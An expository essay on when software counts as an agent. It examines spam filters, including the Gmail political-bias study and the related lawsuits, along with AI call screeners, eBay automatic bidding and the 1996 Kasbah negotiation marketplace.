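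The right λ also depends on the person. Someone waiting to hear from employers might want a λ in the thousands, while someone who only uses an account for shopping might be happy with 5. Most users have never stated a value, so λ is an implicit goal parameter that an engineer sets for people with very different mail. A single value for the whole mailbox is also crude, because losing a newsletter is much less serious than losing a notice of a hospital appointment.

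Other parts of a filter can also encode its goal. Graham said it hardly mattered where he set his threshold, because few messages scored in the middle of the range. He protected his good mail earlier in the calculation, by counting each appearance of a word in good mail twice. For the message above, this would halve all three ratios. The odds would fall to about 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.80, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would deliver it. An auditor who looked only at the threshold would miss this change. The training examples also encode the goal, because whoever labelled them decided what counted as spam.

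A filter's goal is harder to locate than a thermostat's. A thermostat's setting describes a state of the room that anyone can check, whereas a threshold of 0.9 doesn't describe any state of the mailbox. An engineer chose that number to keep the total harm from mistakes low, but the filter need not represent that standard. A standard that the filter doesn't represent is enough for a goal on Russell and Norvig's view, but not on Barnard and Simon's.

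### An assistant with two thresholds

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, let users set the thresholds themselves. Her article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) describes a mail assistant that recorded each situation and what its user did with the message. When a new message arrived, the assistant looked up the most similar situations in its memory, predicted what the user would do, and calculated a confidence level for the prediction.

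The user set two confidence thresholds. The assistant suggested an action and waited for approval if its confidence was above the lower, "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above the higher, "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect afterwards.

Suppose a user sets the threshold for suggesting an action at 0.6 and the threshold for taking it automatically at 0.9. She has filed nearly every issue of a newsletter under "Reading", so the assistant predicts with 0.95 confidence that she will do so again, and it files the new issue for her. For a note from a new colleague, its confidence is only 0.7, so it suggests a folder. If its confidence were 0.3, it would do nothing.

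The "do-it" threshold works like the threshold in a spam filter. If the confidence figures are accurate, choosing 0.9 means treating a wrong action as nine times as bad as having to do the job oneself. The user may never have thought of it that way, but she chose the number and can raise it if too many actions turn out to be wrong. Gmail's users can report mistakes but can't set the threshold themselves.

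Between 0.6 and 0.9, the assistant needs the user's approval for each action, and above 0.9 it has standing permission to act. Maes thought people would gradually come to trust such an assistant as they saw what it would do. Someone could start with the "do-it" threshold so high that the assistant never acted alone, and lower it later. Because the user grants this permission, the assistant has a better claim than an ordinary spam filter to be an agent in the representative sense, even if the filter makes fewer mistakes.

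### Labelling and deleting

Two programs may contain the same classifier, but one writes a spam score of "0.97" beside a message and the other deletes the message. Whether only the second is an agent depends on how much weight a definition gives to having an effect.

Bent sets three minimum requirements for an agent:

- environmental impact: it takes actions that change its surroundings in a meaningful and lasting way, which others can observe or measure;
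- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives through planning and action over several steps, and its goals adapt to the environment;
- state awareness: it keeps an up-to-date representation of its surroundings, which lasts between interactions and influences its decisions.

She places basic classifiers below the threshold for agency because they turn inputs into outputs without intervening in anything or pursuing a goal. A classifier connected to a delete command does intervene, since the recipient will never answer the deleted message and the sender may notice the silence. But the program still handles each message separately, with a fixed target and no plan, so it meets one of the three requirements.

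Suppose the provider retrains the filter every night on the messages that users reported as spam. The filter's numbers then form a lasting record of those reports and affect every later decision. That might satisfy the third requirement, although a table of word frequencies describes spam in general rather than tracking what is in this mailbox today. The filter still fails the second requirement, because it applies its new numbers to one message at a time, and Bent explicitly excludes systems that only optimise.

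So neither change makes a filter meet her standard. A mail program that planned could meet it, even with the classifier from 1998. It might hold back a doubtful message, look up when the sender registered the web address, ask whether the recipient was expecting an invoice, and only then decide.

Bent's examples don't all fit her requirements, however. She grades agents on five dimensions, which are meant only for systems that already meet her three minimum requirements. Her example of the lowest grade of learning is a document classifier that updates its thresholds through periodic training on checked data. A spam filter retrained overnight is almost the same. Perhaps she meant only to illustrate that grade of learning, but then the example is not necessarily an agent. She also faults static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, for being unable to learn. Yet learning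 is not one of the three requirements, and a standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies even though, by her account, it can't improve with experience either.

Recommendation systems are one of her borderline cases. They may count as agents when they keep a lasting record of each user, clearly work towards better recommendations and affect what people do. A mail filter that keeps a separate history for each user comes close to that description, because it also predicts what someone wants to see.

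Other researchers readily count mail filters as agents. *OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that lists email filtering and prioritisation among the common uses of AI agents. Drawing on that review, it describes agents as autonomous, focused on a narrow task, and able to react and adapt. A filter that learns from reports arguably has all of these properties. The list doesn't include multi-step planning, which Bent requires, and that requirement accounts for most of the disagreement.

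### What an outside observer can see

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require less of an agent than Bent does, and use a mail filter as one of their examples. They say an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

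Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Floridi and Sanders considered a program that filters unwanted mail and learns its user's preferences. An observer who sees only the mail going in and the filtered mail coming out sees a program that changes its behaviour to suit the user, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can read the code sees a fixed procedure updating stored numbers, and at that level the rules never change. Floridi and Sanders said the same of a noughts-and-crosses machine that learns to play.

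The spam filter is a good example of adaptability but a less clear one of autonomy, because a filter that does nothing until a message or a click arrives never changes state unprompted. A filter that retrains itself on a schedule does change state unprompted, at least to an observer who can't see the timer that starts it.

Mail users can almost never read their spam filter's code. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), computer scientists at North Carolina State University, tested three filters under the same limitation in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. During the 2020 US election, they opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates.

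They left 66 of the accounts untouched. The other 36 tested whether the filters responded to their users. On each service, the researchers read every message in four accounts daily. In four more they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in the last four they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail responded strongly to the moves:

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam |
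|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Outlook, which had sent most campaign mail to spam, changed little when the researchers moved that mail to the inbox. The share it marked as spam fell by about 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. Yahoo's share also fell only slightly. When the researchers instead moved inbox mail to spam, Yahoo began to mark more mail from both parties as spam, and ended up treating the two almost equally. Outlook barely changed, partly because it had so little mail left to block. Reading the messages made almost no difference on any of the three services.

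At the level of abstraction that Floridi and Sanders describe, then, Gmail's filter was adaptable. Yahoo's adapted when the researchers rejected mail but hardly at all when they rescued it, and Outlook's showed little sign of learning from either. The groups were small, and no ordinary person rescues every message in the spam folder every five days, so the result only shows what Gmail's filter could do with an unusually clear signal. We can't tell from it whether Gmail retrained a model for each account, for example, or followed a fixed rule such as "deliver mail from any sender this user has rescued". Under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, either filter would count as adaptable as long as nobody could see inside it. Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter, because a filter passes only if its rule would change if its actions had different effects.

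A filter that learns from corrections also affects its own training. People rarely look in the spam folder, so they rarely correct good messages that land there, and the filter gets much less evidence about that mistake than about the spam it lets through. In Franklin and Graesser's terms, what the filter does now affects what it senses later, a condition their payroll program failed.

### Whom the filter serves

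Whether a filter adapts bears on whether it acts. To be an agent in the representative sense, it also needs a principal, and there are at least two candidates, the user and Google. According to Iqbal and colleagues, Google defines spam as content that the user doesn't want, which suggests that the principal is the user. But Google builds the filter, chooses the threshold and can change either overnight. It also has interests of its own, such as avoiding trouble with regulators. And the filter learns from everyone's reports, so a user may lose mail she wanted because thousands of strangers complained about it.

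In the untouched accounts in the North Carolina study, the filters used only their default settings. The researchers analysed 318,108 messages from all the accounts, sent between July and November 2020. In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked a far larger share of Republican mail than Democratic mail as spam, as the table above shows. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic mail and 75.4% of Republican mail, and Yahoo also marked more Democratic mail. The age, sex and ethnicity that the researchers assigned to an account made no difference.

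Iqbal and colleagues tested whether the messages themselves explained the gap. They compared Republican and Democratic messages that were alike in features such as length, links and capital letters, and then messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison.

That is good evidence of unequal treatment, but weaker evidence of its cause. The researchers could match messages only on what they could see, and none of the providers had disclosed which features its filter used. If other Gmail users had reported Republican campaigns more often, a filter that learned from those reports would have produced a gap without anyone at Google intending it. Gmail also marked a larger share of a party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, and this was about equally true of both parties.

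The Republican National Committee (RNC) drew a stronger conclusion. In October 2022 it sued Google, accusing the company of suppressing its fundraising emails before the midterm elections, which Google denied (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The study was central to the RNC's case. The researchers objected to the RNC's reading of their work, according to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), a post sharply critical of the suit.

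*The Conservative Bias Panic Comes for Gmail's Spam Detection*, a legal blog post, objected that the RNC's suit against Google treated email providers as agents of senders, when they should be agents of their users. The RNC's theory was that Google, like a postal carrier, had a duty to senders to deliver their mail. If Google owed senders that duty, its spam filter could hardly block anything.

A district court dismissed the case against Google, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The appeals judges described filtering as "a service that Google provides to its users", although the RNC had said that it wasn't one. They added that a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful filtering. The ruling isn't a precedent, and no court decided whether the filter had been biased, because the case ended before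 trial.

A filter can serve users without representing them, just as a car wash serves drivers without acting in their place. *Section 230 Preempts Lawsuit Over Unwanted Gmail Spam* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) describes the case of Francesse Senat Dor, a Gmail user who sued because the filter had let abusive messages through. She also lost. The court held that choosing what to screen is a publisher's decision, which a US law known as Section 230 protects, and it found no "special relationship" of custody or control between Google and Dor. The case settles little, because she had no lawyer and her claims were weak in other ways. Still, she could not hold Google to a duty, as a principal normally can with an agent.

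The RNC complained about blocked messages and Dor about delivered ones. λ sets the relative weight of these two mistakes, so with the same classifier, moving the threshold to satisfy one complainant would make things worse for the other.

A US regulator has since argued that a biased filter would wrong the recipient. In August 2025, political consultants working for Republicans claimed that Gmail was flagging links to the Republican donation site WinRed but not to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traces how their memo reached the *New York Post* and then Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 28 August Ferguson wrote to the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), argues that consumers expect to hear from candidates they have chosen, and that a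 filter which prevents this may be unfair or deceptive. In effect, it accuses Google of disloyalty to its own users. The letter relies on press reports, public comments and the RNC's lawsuit. Ferguson didn't announce an investigation but warned that one could follow. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" whatever a sender's politics, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

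Later evidence suggests that one of Gmail's goal parameters may not have been Google's own. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to the Republicans, describes a study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama. They estimate that Republicans lost $117 million in donations over two periods in 2025 when Gmail diverted their mail. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using a blocklist of suspicious web addresses that September. Google disputes the method, and the article concedes that the study doesn't establish political bias. If the blocklist was the cause, whoever compiled it helped decide what Gmail users saw, and probably few of those users knew it existed.

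Google has also made exceptions for political senders. It ran a pilot from September 2022 to January 2023, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*, and opened a new programme on 8 September 2026. Engadget's *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* reports that political committees can escape the filter if they verify their domain and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google announced the change quietly, in a post on its help pages, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. *Verified, not invited*, a post by Mailgun, which sends bulk mail, disputes that this is a bypass, because any sender must meet roughly the same conditions to reach the inbox.

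For the recipient, though, the programme replaces one hidden threshold with another. Google told *The New York Times* that the programme keeps people "fully in control of their inboxes". They can still report a message as spam, but Google decided that a committee can stay in the programme as long as recipients report fewer than 0.3% of its messages. For a committee that sends 100,000 messages, that means fewer than 300 reports, and people who delete the mail without reporting it don't count.

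## Call screening under a user's standing permission

A call screener often starts working only after the phone's owner turns it on, whereas few people asked for their spam filter. The owner gives permission once, and it then covers calls from strangers about matters she couldn't have foreseen. This makes call screening a better test than mail filtering of whether software acts in someone's place. Some newer screeners also hold conversations and make small decisions, which is relevant to whether they act at all.

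Suppose a clinic has a cancellation and calls a patient at 10:15 to offer her an appointment that afternoon. She has waited months for one, but she hasn't saved the clinic's number and is in a meeting until 11:00. If the clinic can't reach her within half an hour, it will offer the appointment to someone else.

### One call through three designs

The simplest screener is a program in the phone company's network that checks each incoming number against a block list of numbers the company considers bad. If the clinic's number isn't on the list, the patient's phone rings in her meeting. If it is, perhaps because a fraudster has been faking that number, the call ends before her phone rings. The program checks only the number, so nothing the receptionist could say would change the result. The patient's only decision may have been to choose the phone company, and the callers may be its customers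 too.

Markus (2025), AT&T's chief data and AI officer, writes in *Tired of Screening Spam Calls?* that the company blocks or labels more than 2 billion robocalls a month. Blocking a call, unlike labeling it "suspected spam", takes the decision to answer away from the person being called.

A phone can instead question the caller. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* explains how Call Screen does this on the company's Pixel phones. The owner picks a basic, medium or maximum protection level in advance, and the settings cover spam, possibly faked numbers and first-time callers. Call Screen is off by default, according to Google, so the patient must have turned it on. The clinic's call then goes like this:

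1. The phone looks for the number in her contacts. It isn't there, so the phone stays quiet and shows a notice that it is screening an unknown number.
2. An automated voice asks who is calling and why.
3. The receptionist replies. If the patient taps the notice, she can read the conversation as it happens.
4. If the software classes the call as spam, it hangs up. Otherwise the phone rings and shows her what the receptionist said.

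The patient authorised the software's questions to callers weeks ago, when she changed a setting. During the call, she decides only whether to answer, and she doesn't get that choice if the software misclassifies the clinic's call as spam. She can read the transcript on her phone afterwards, but by then she may have lost the appointment.

Call Screen also has a manual mode, in which screening starts only when the user taps a button on the incoming call. She reads the caller's reply and then picks up, hangs up, or chooses a response, such as asking whether the matter is urgent. She directs the screening case by case, so this mode is little use when she isn't looking at her phone.

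Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* describes three settings for calls from unsaved numbers. "Never" lets them ring normally, "Silence" silences them, and "Ask Reason for Calling" screens them. To screen a call, the phone asks for a name and a reason, then rings and displays the answer, according to iPhone Life's *Stop Unknown Callers with Call Screening on iPhone*, a guide to the iOS 26 version. Apple handles suspected spam through a separate setting. So the iPhone's owner gives the phone standing permission to question callers but judges their answers herself.

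Apple, rather than the owner, sets one exception to call screening on the iPhone. If the owner calls the emergency services, screening turns off for 24 hours, presumably because a hospital or police officer might call back from an unfamiliar number. This exception is an implicit goal parameter, and most owners would probably approve of it if they knew about it.

The third design is a conversational assistant that decides for itself whether a call is worth interrupting the user. Microsoft offers one called Intelligent Call Delegation, formerly Copilot Call Delegation, to some users of Teams, its workplace communication program, before general release. The user chooses in advance whether it screens internal or external calls, whether suspected spam goes to voicemail, and whether it may schedule follow-up meetings. If she allows scheduling, she also sets her available hours and how far ahead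 people can book.

When the clinic calls the patient, an automated attendant says it isn't a person and asks the reason for the call. The patient gets a notification and can pick up at any point. If she doesn't, the attendant may put an urgent call through to her with the topic on the screen, or book a callback.

The outcome therefore depends on what the software treats as urgent. Her phone rings if a same-day appointment counts. Otherwise, the attendant might book a callback for Wednesday, within the hours she set, and she would lose the appointment. She authorised both outcomes without choosing between them. Microsoft doesn't explain how the software judges urgency, so she knows as little about this threshold as about her spam filter's.

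AT&T began testing a similar "digital receptionist" with customers in September 2025. Telecompetitor's *AT&T Begins Testing AI Receptionist to Fight Spam Calls* reports that the customer sets requirements for callers' answers and keeps a "do not screen" list for doctors, family members and others. The receptionist puts a caller through if the answers meet the requirements, and otherwise takes a message or disconnects. The customer can follow a live transcript and take over. The receptionist can also accept a delivery window on its own, so the customer's permission covers small arrangements with other people as well as call sorting, though whether such an arrangement binds the customer is a legal question.

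A standing permission can also lapse without the user noticing. A Pixel phone may not screen calls automatically while it is connected to headphones. During early access, Microsoft limits each screened call to four minutes and each organisation to 15,000 minutes a month. Once the monthly minutes run out, calls may go back to the user's old routing or to voicemail. The clinic might therefore reach the attendant on the 3rd of the month and a voicemail greeting on the 28th.

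### The user's role during a call

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades systems by how far their developers designed them to work without the user. It names five levels after the role that remains for her:

- operator (level 1): she plans and directs the work, and the system helps when she calls on it;
- collaborator (level 2): she and the system share the planning and the work, and she can take over its part at any time;
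- consultant (level 3): the system leads and asks for her advice, and she can request changes but may be unable to take over;
- approver (level 4): the system involves her only when it is stuck or needs her consent to a consequential action;
- observer (level 5): she can watch a log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

The essay illustrates all five levels with one research request, given each time to an agent with the same model and tools. It does this to show that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer could likewise move a call screener from one level to another without improving its speech recognition. Applied to the patient's call, the definitions give roughly these results:

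| Design | What it does without asking her | What she can do during the call | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block list | Ends the call | Nothing | Observer, if the scale applies |
| Call Screen, manual | Nothing | Choose each response, pick up or hang up | Operator |
| Call Screen, automatic | Questions the caller and hangs up on spam | Read the transcript and answer if the phone rings | Approver, but observer for spam |
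| iPhone, "Ask Reason for Calling" | Questions the caller | Read the answer and decide whether to pick up | Approver |
| Teams and AT&T assistants | Question the caller, then connect the call, take a message or arrange something | Take over at any time | Approver, with a collaborator's power to take over |

The scale may not apply to the block list, because the essay defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model. A list of numbers contains no model, although a phone company might use one to compile it. If the scale does apply, the crudest design gets the highest level, because the user has no part in the call. This fits the essay's view that a system with modest abilities can work autonomously on a simple, well-defined task. A high level means only that the user is absent, so the software may still decide badly.

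The conversational assistants fit the scale less well, because each level combines what the user has to do with what she is able to do. A patient whose phone is face down on the table isn't even an observer, but if she sees the notification and picks up, she takes over the work, as a collaborator can. The essay bases the level on the system's design, but the design of these assistants doesn't settle the user's role before a call comes in.

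The essay also proposes a way to measure autonomy. An evaluator first runs the system without a user, and the system counts as level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds user involvement one level at a time until it reaches that rate. Suppose the required rate is 95%. A call screener that handles 91 of 100 test calls correctly alone, and 97 when a user can give approvals, is level 4. If an engineer then improves the speech recognition so that the screener handles 96 calls correctly alone, it moves up to level 5, although nobody has changed how it involves its user. This fits poorly with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

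### Authorised, but not an agent

The five levels describe a system's relationship with its user and take for granted that the system is an agent. Ferreira makes that a separate question, and a system has to meet all five of his requirements at least partly:

- standing intent: the system has a lasting commitment, such as protecting the patient's meetings from trivial calls, which persists while nobody is ringing;
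- situated perception: it takes in what is happening around it;
- significance appraisal: it evaluates how much the situation matters, given its commitments;
- constrained selection: it chooses among the behaviours it has permission for, including waiting and doing nothing;
- feedback with revision: the results of its behaviour change what it does later.

A thermostat, for example, gets half credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its own switching but never changes its rule.

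Ferreira calls authorisation a mandate, meaning a record that the principal creates by her own act, that causes the system to act on her behalf, and that she can revoke. A system that has a mandate but fails at least one of the five requirements is a delegated system. His examples include thermostats, scheduled automation rules and chatbots without lasting memory. A system that has no mandate and also fails at least one of the requirements is an unmandated system.

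Turning on Call Screen seems to create a mandate. The phone questions callers for the patient only because she turned the feature on, and she can turn it off again. Raising the protection level from medium to maximum just adjusts a service she has already authorised. If a phone company applies a block list to every customer without asking, she has given no mandate for it.

However, the boundary is a fine one. Ferreira accepts a thermostat's set point as a minimal mandate because the person who sets it gives the device its task. He rejects the user-set thresholds in assistants like Pattie Maes's mail assistant, arguing that they tune a service whose goals the software learned. But someone who sets a "do-it" threshold has decided when software may act in her place, which looks at least as much like delegation as setting a thermostat to 20°C.

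Ferreira also distinguishes a standing permission from an instruction. An instruction has to come from someone with authority over the system and tell it to act now. The patient's setting isn't an instruction in this sense, because she chose it weeks before the call. The receptionist's "please put me through" isn't one either, because the receptionist has no authority over the patient's phone, so her words are only evidence about the call. This matters because anyone can dial a number, and fraudsters often claim that a matter is urgent.

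### The listed contact and the busy calendar

Significance appraisal is the hardest of the five requirements for a call screener to meet, because Ferreira sets two conditions even for partial credit. The first is enrichment, which means the evaluation must draw on something the system keeps beyond the current input, such as memories of earlier calls or a picture of the user's situation. The second is gradedness, which means the evaluation must weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule.

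The rule "if the caller is a saved contact, put the call through" probably satisfies enrichment, because the contact list gives a number a meaning it wouldn't have on its own. But the rule fails gradedness, because it puts the patient's brother through whether he has had an accident or forgotten a streaming password. Adding conditions doesn't help. Ferreira describes a rule that escalates a message if its sender is marked as important and the calendar shows a meeting. Although this rule uses two stored facts, he says it still only tests a fixed condition.

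A screener that judges only the caller's words has the opposite problem, because it might rate urgency on a fine scale, from an opinion poll to a house fire, without using anything it keeps between calls. Ferreira rules out the chatbot without lasting memory for this reason. His "agentic chat assistant" qualifies as a minimal delegated agent because it can use its memory and tools to judge what matters, though its other scores are the same as the chatbot's.

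An assistant that weighed urgency against the calendar could satisfy both conditions. It might multiply the probability that a call is genuine by the harm of missing it, and put the call through if the result exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. If it estimates a probability of 0.8 and a harm of 10 for the clinic, the result is 8. If it estimates a probability of 0.9 and a harm of 1 for a survey company, the result is 0.9.

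| What the calendar shows | Cost of interrupting | Clinic (8) | Survey company (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hour | 1 | Put through | Take a message |
| Ordinary meeting | 5 | Put through | Take a message |
| Job interview | 9 | Take a message | Take a message |

Ferreira's formal model works similarly. A commitment can lead to behaviour only when its "readiness" exceeds a threshold, which generally rises with the cost of interruption and the uncertainty of the situation, and falls with urgency and the harm that inaction might cause. He points out that attackers can exploit this by exaggerating a message's urgency to lower the threshold, as a fraudster would by claiming to ring from a daughter's school.

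Neither product clearly works like this assistant. Microsoft says that Intelligent Call Delegation acts on the user's availability and can detect when she is out of the office. But it also lists as a known issue that the software ignores presence status, the Teams indicator of whether someone is free or busy, and screens calls only by the user's settings. So the patient's meeting may not affect how the software screens calls.

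Android Authority's *AT&T is launching a digital bouncer to block unwanted calls* (2025) reports that AT&T's receptionist assesses how urgent a call is. TeckNexus' *AT&T Tests AI Receptionist to Block Spam Calls* adds that the receptionist can use the customer's calling history to let frequent contacts through. These two features would not be enough if the receptionist used the history only to decide who skips the questions and judged urgency only from the caller's words, because no single evaluation would then both draw on memory and weigh what matters.

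Based on these descriptions, either product could be a delegated agent or a delegated system. For such cases, Ferreira advises marking the doubtful score as "placement-critical" and, where useful, giving the alternative classification as well. The simpler screeners, Call Screen and the iPhone's, are easier to classify. Both use stored contacts to decide whom to question, but neither company describes its screener as weighing the call against the owner's situation, so both are delegated systems as described.

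### Whether weighing is more than a long rule

A programmer could replace the calendar assistant's comparison with fixed rules. If the software rounds its estimate of the harm to a whole number from 0 to 10, and the calendar has three kinds of entry, there are only 33 combinations. The programmer could write one rule for each, such as "if the harm is 8 and she is in an ordinary meeting, put the call through". Given the same rounding, these rules would treat every call as the comparison does, so callers could not tell which version had answered.

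A call screener that changes its urgency threshold with the situation is still following a rule. For example, "Ring if urgency is above 5 in a meeting or above 1 in a free hour" is an ordinary rule with two conditions.

The list is much harder to write for the earlier step, where the software turns the caller's words into an estimate of harm. Even a caller who knew only 20 words could give about 10 trillion ten-word answers. A trained model covers them with far fewer numbers, and it can respond sensibly to an answer that no programmer expected. The difference is important in practice, but it is one of degree. A longer list would come closer to the model, and the model also follows a fixed procedure once training ends.

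Ferreira could reply that what matters is the role an element plays in organising behaviour, not whether a list could reproduce the output. Weighing puts different considerations on one scale. If the patient decides that meetings matter less to her, one change to the cost of interruption adjusts every later decision, whereas the programmer with the list would have to edit every line about meetings.

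This is a real difference in structure, but much simpler software has it too. The mail filter SpamAssassin also puts many signs on one scale, by giving them points. If a common scale is enough for gradedness, this points system is graded. If not, Ferreira needs to say what else weighing involves, which his contrast with "a fixed rule" doesn't settle. Under his scheme, whether a system can be an agent then depends on a judgement about degree, because a system with no appraisal isn't an agent and one with partial appraisal may be.

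The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that two people would classify the same call screener the same way. Ferreira lists the reliability of such scoring among his open problems. There is also no evidence yet that systems that meet all five requirements serve their users better. Ferreira works for the company Wyrde AI and intends the theory to guide the development of always-present personal assistants. Of his seven example systems, only an assistant of this kind gets full marks for its form of agency, and it is a target he describes, not an existing product. His distinction between permission and agency doesn't depend on any of this and is useful even to someone who rejects his account of weighing.

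### Calls that people wanted

The patient needs the clinic's call to get through, but the companies' descriptions of these services give no figures for how often screening stops wanted calls, such as those from clinics or survey researchers. Markus gives no error rate for AT&T's total of 2 billion calls a month, which combines blocked and labelled calls. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of those calls were wanted, screening would affect 2 million wanted calls a month. AT&T also declined Telecompetitor's request to try the digital receptionist.

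The companies acknowledge the risk in their advice to users. Apple tells iPhone owners to save important numbers, such as those of a child's school and the doctor's office. Google's *Keep your calls private* suggests turning off automatic screening for owners who don't want to miss important calls from people outside their contacts. Google also warns that Call Screen won't always fully understand what a caller said.

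Saving numbers helps only with callers the owner can anticipate. The patient could have saved the clinic's main number, but the receptionist might call from a different line. A survey firm that picks phone numbers at random can't be in anyone's contacts, and its calls will rarely seem urgent. If people who screen their calls hold different opinions from people who don't, losing them would bias the survey's results as well as shrink its sample.

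A fair measurement would need records from callers, because the users' own records would miss some of the losses. Teams doesn't write a summary when a caller hangs up early, so a busy receptionist who gives up when an automated voice answers leaves no summary of why she called. Researchers could switch screening on for a random half of a group of willing patients and have their clinics note which calls reached somebody.

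## Automatic bidding in online marketplaces

An eBay buyer who uses automatic bidding states her goal exactly, as a dollar amount, so the software doesn't have to estimate it the way a call screener estimates what its owner would consider urgent. The difficulty is that her bids compete with bids that the same kind of software places for other people, and it isn't obvious whether the software decides anything once she has entered the amount.

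### Fifty dollars against forty

eBay's help page *Automatic bidding* tells buyers to enter the highest price they are willing to pay. eBay then bids for them in increments, by just enough to keep them in the lead and never above their limit. The increments grow with the price, for example from 50 cents between $5 and $24.99 to $1 between $25 and $99.99. *eBay auction vs Buy It Now?*, an Australian government guide from Be Connected, adds that eBay keeps each limit confidential and makes the bids for everyone in the auction.

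Suppose Rosa and Tom both want a used camera with a starting price of $30:

1. Rosa enters a limit of $50. Nobody else has bid, so the price stays at $30.
2. Tom sees $30 on the screen and enters a limit of $40.
3. eBay's software bids for each of them against the other until it reaches Tom's limit. Almost at once, the page shows a price of $41, with Rosa in the lead.
4. eBay tells Tom that he has lost the lead and can raise his limit. He doesn't, and Rosa buys the camera for $41.

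If Tom had entered his $40 first, the price would still have been $41. The winner pays the second-highest limit plus one increment, or her own limit if that is lower. If Tom's limit had been $49.50, the price would have been $50, the winner's own limit, rather than $50.50.

Economists call this a second-price auction, because Rosa's limit determines whether she wins but Tom's determines what she pays. If the camera is worth $50 to her, entering $45 would save her nothing against Tom, and she would lose the camera to someone with a limit of $47. If she entered $60, she might have to pay $56 for it. So she should enter $50, as long as her bid doesn't affect what other people bid.

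Rosa has given eBay standing permission to commit her to a purchase, since eBay's *How bidding works* describes a bid as "a binding contract". Whether software can itself make a contract is a legal question. eBay also bids for Tom and has access to both limits. A human agent in that position would have an obvious conflict of interest. The arrangement is tolerable on eBay largely because the published rule prevents the software from favouring either of them.

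### A marketplace of selling programs

In 1996, Pattie Maes, who had designed the mail assistant with two thresholds, and her student Anthony Chavez built a web marketplace in which users gave programs much more detailed instructions. Their paper *Kasbah* describes how these programs, which they called agents, haggled with one another. A seller set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, and a curve for lowering the price from the first to the second. Buying programs started with a low offer and raised it up to a maximum. Users could also require the program to get their approval before it closed a deal.

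The asking price could fall along a linear, quadratic or cubic curve. If a seller wants 100 but will accept 50, the asking price halfway to the deadline is 75 if it falls linearly, 87.50 if it falls with the square of the time elapsed, and 93.75 if it falls with the cube.

Chavez and Maes print the record of one sale of an ace of spades. The seller's price was set to fall in a straight line from 100 to 50 in just under four minutes. One buyer's offer was set to rise from 70 to 110 in just under five minutes.

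| Seconds since the start | Seller's price | Buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 96 | 73 |
| 39 | 91 | 75 |
| 58 | 87 | 78 |
| 77 | 83 | 81 |
| 96 | 79 | 83 |

After 96 seconds the selling program offered the card at 79, and the buying program accepted. If the buying program had gone first, it would have offered 83, and the selling program would have accepted. The 83, which is the last figure in the buyer's column, isn't in the record but follows from the buyer's settings. Kasbah randomized the order of the programs in each cycle, so chance determined which user gained the difference of 4.

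### What users made of literal obedience

The first people to try Kasbah were about ten students and a faculty member, who traded playing cards for play money over two days. Their selling programs accepted the first offer that met the current asking price, even if a better one was available. Most participants knew how the programs worked but were still disappointed when the programs did "dumb" things that no person would do. The programs had followed the price instructions, but the sellers also wanted the best price on offer, and none of the settings covered that. In *Kasbah*, his thesis on the project, Chavez (1997) called the behaviour an oversight in his code and said he had fixed it in later versions.

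The two accounts of this test differ somewhat on what users wanted instead. Chavez and Maes reported that users wanted programs that reason more like people, and pointed out that nobody tells an estate agent to switch from a cubic price curve to a linear one. Many users would have let the program choose the desired price. In the thesis, however, Chavez wrote that most participants asked for more market information so that they could set the controls better themselves, and that he was somewhat surprised that they did not ask for more complex behaviour. Perhaps people wanted better results without giving up control. The participants all came from Chavez's research group, which studied software agents, so their wishes may not have been typical.

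*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a larger trial held on 30 October 1996 at a symposium for people from industry. Each of the 171 participants received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. They could trade nine kinds of goods, such as mugs, watches and cameras, by setting up programs at 20 kiosks. At the end of the day, they could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits. Every program had a 5 p.m. deadline. The three curves were now called "anxious" (linear), "cool-headed" (quadratic), and "frugal" or "greedy" (cubic). When a program made a deal, its owner received a page and had to honour the deal.

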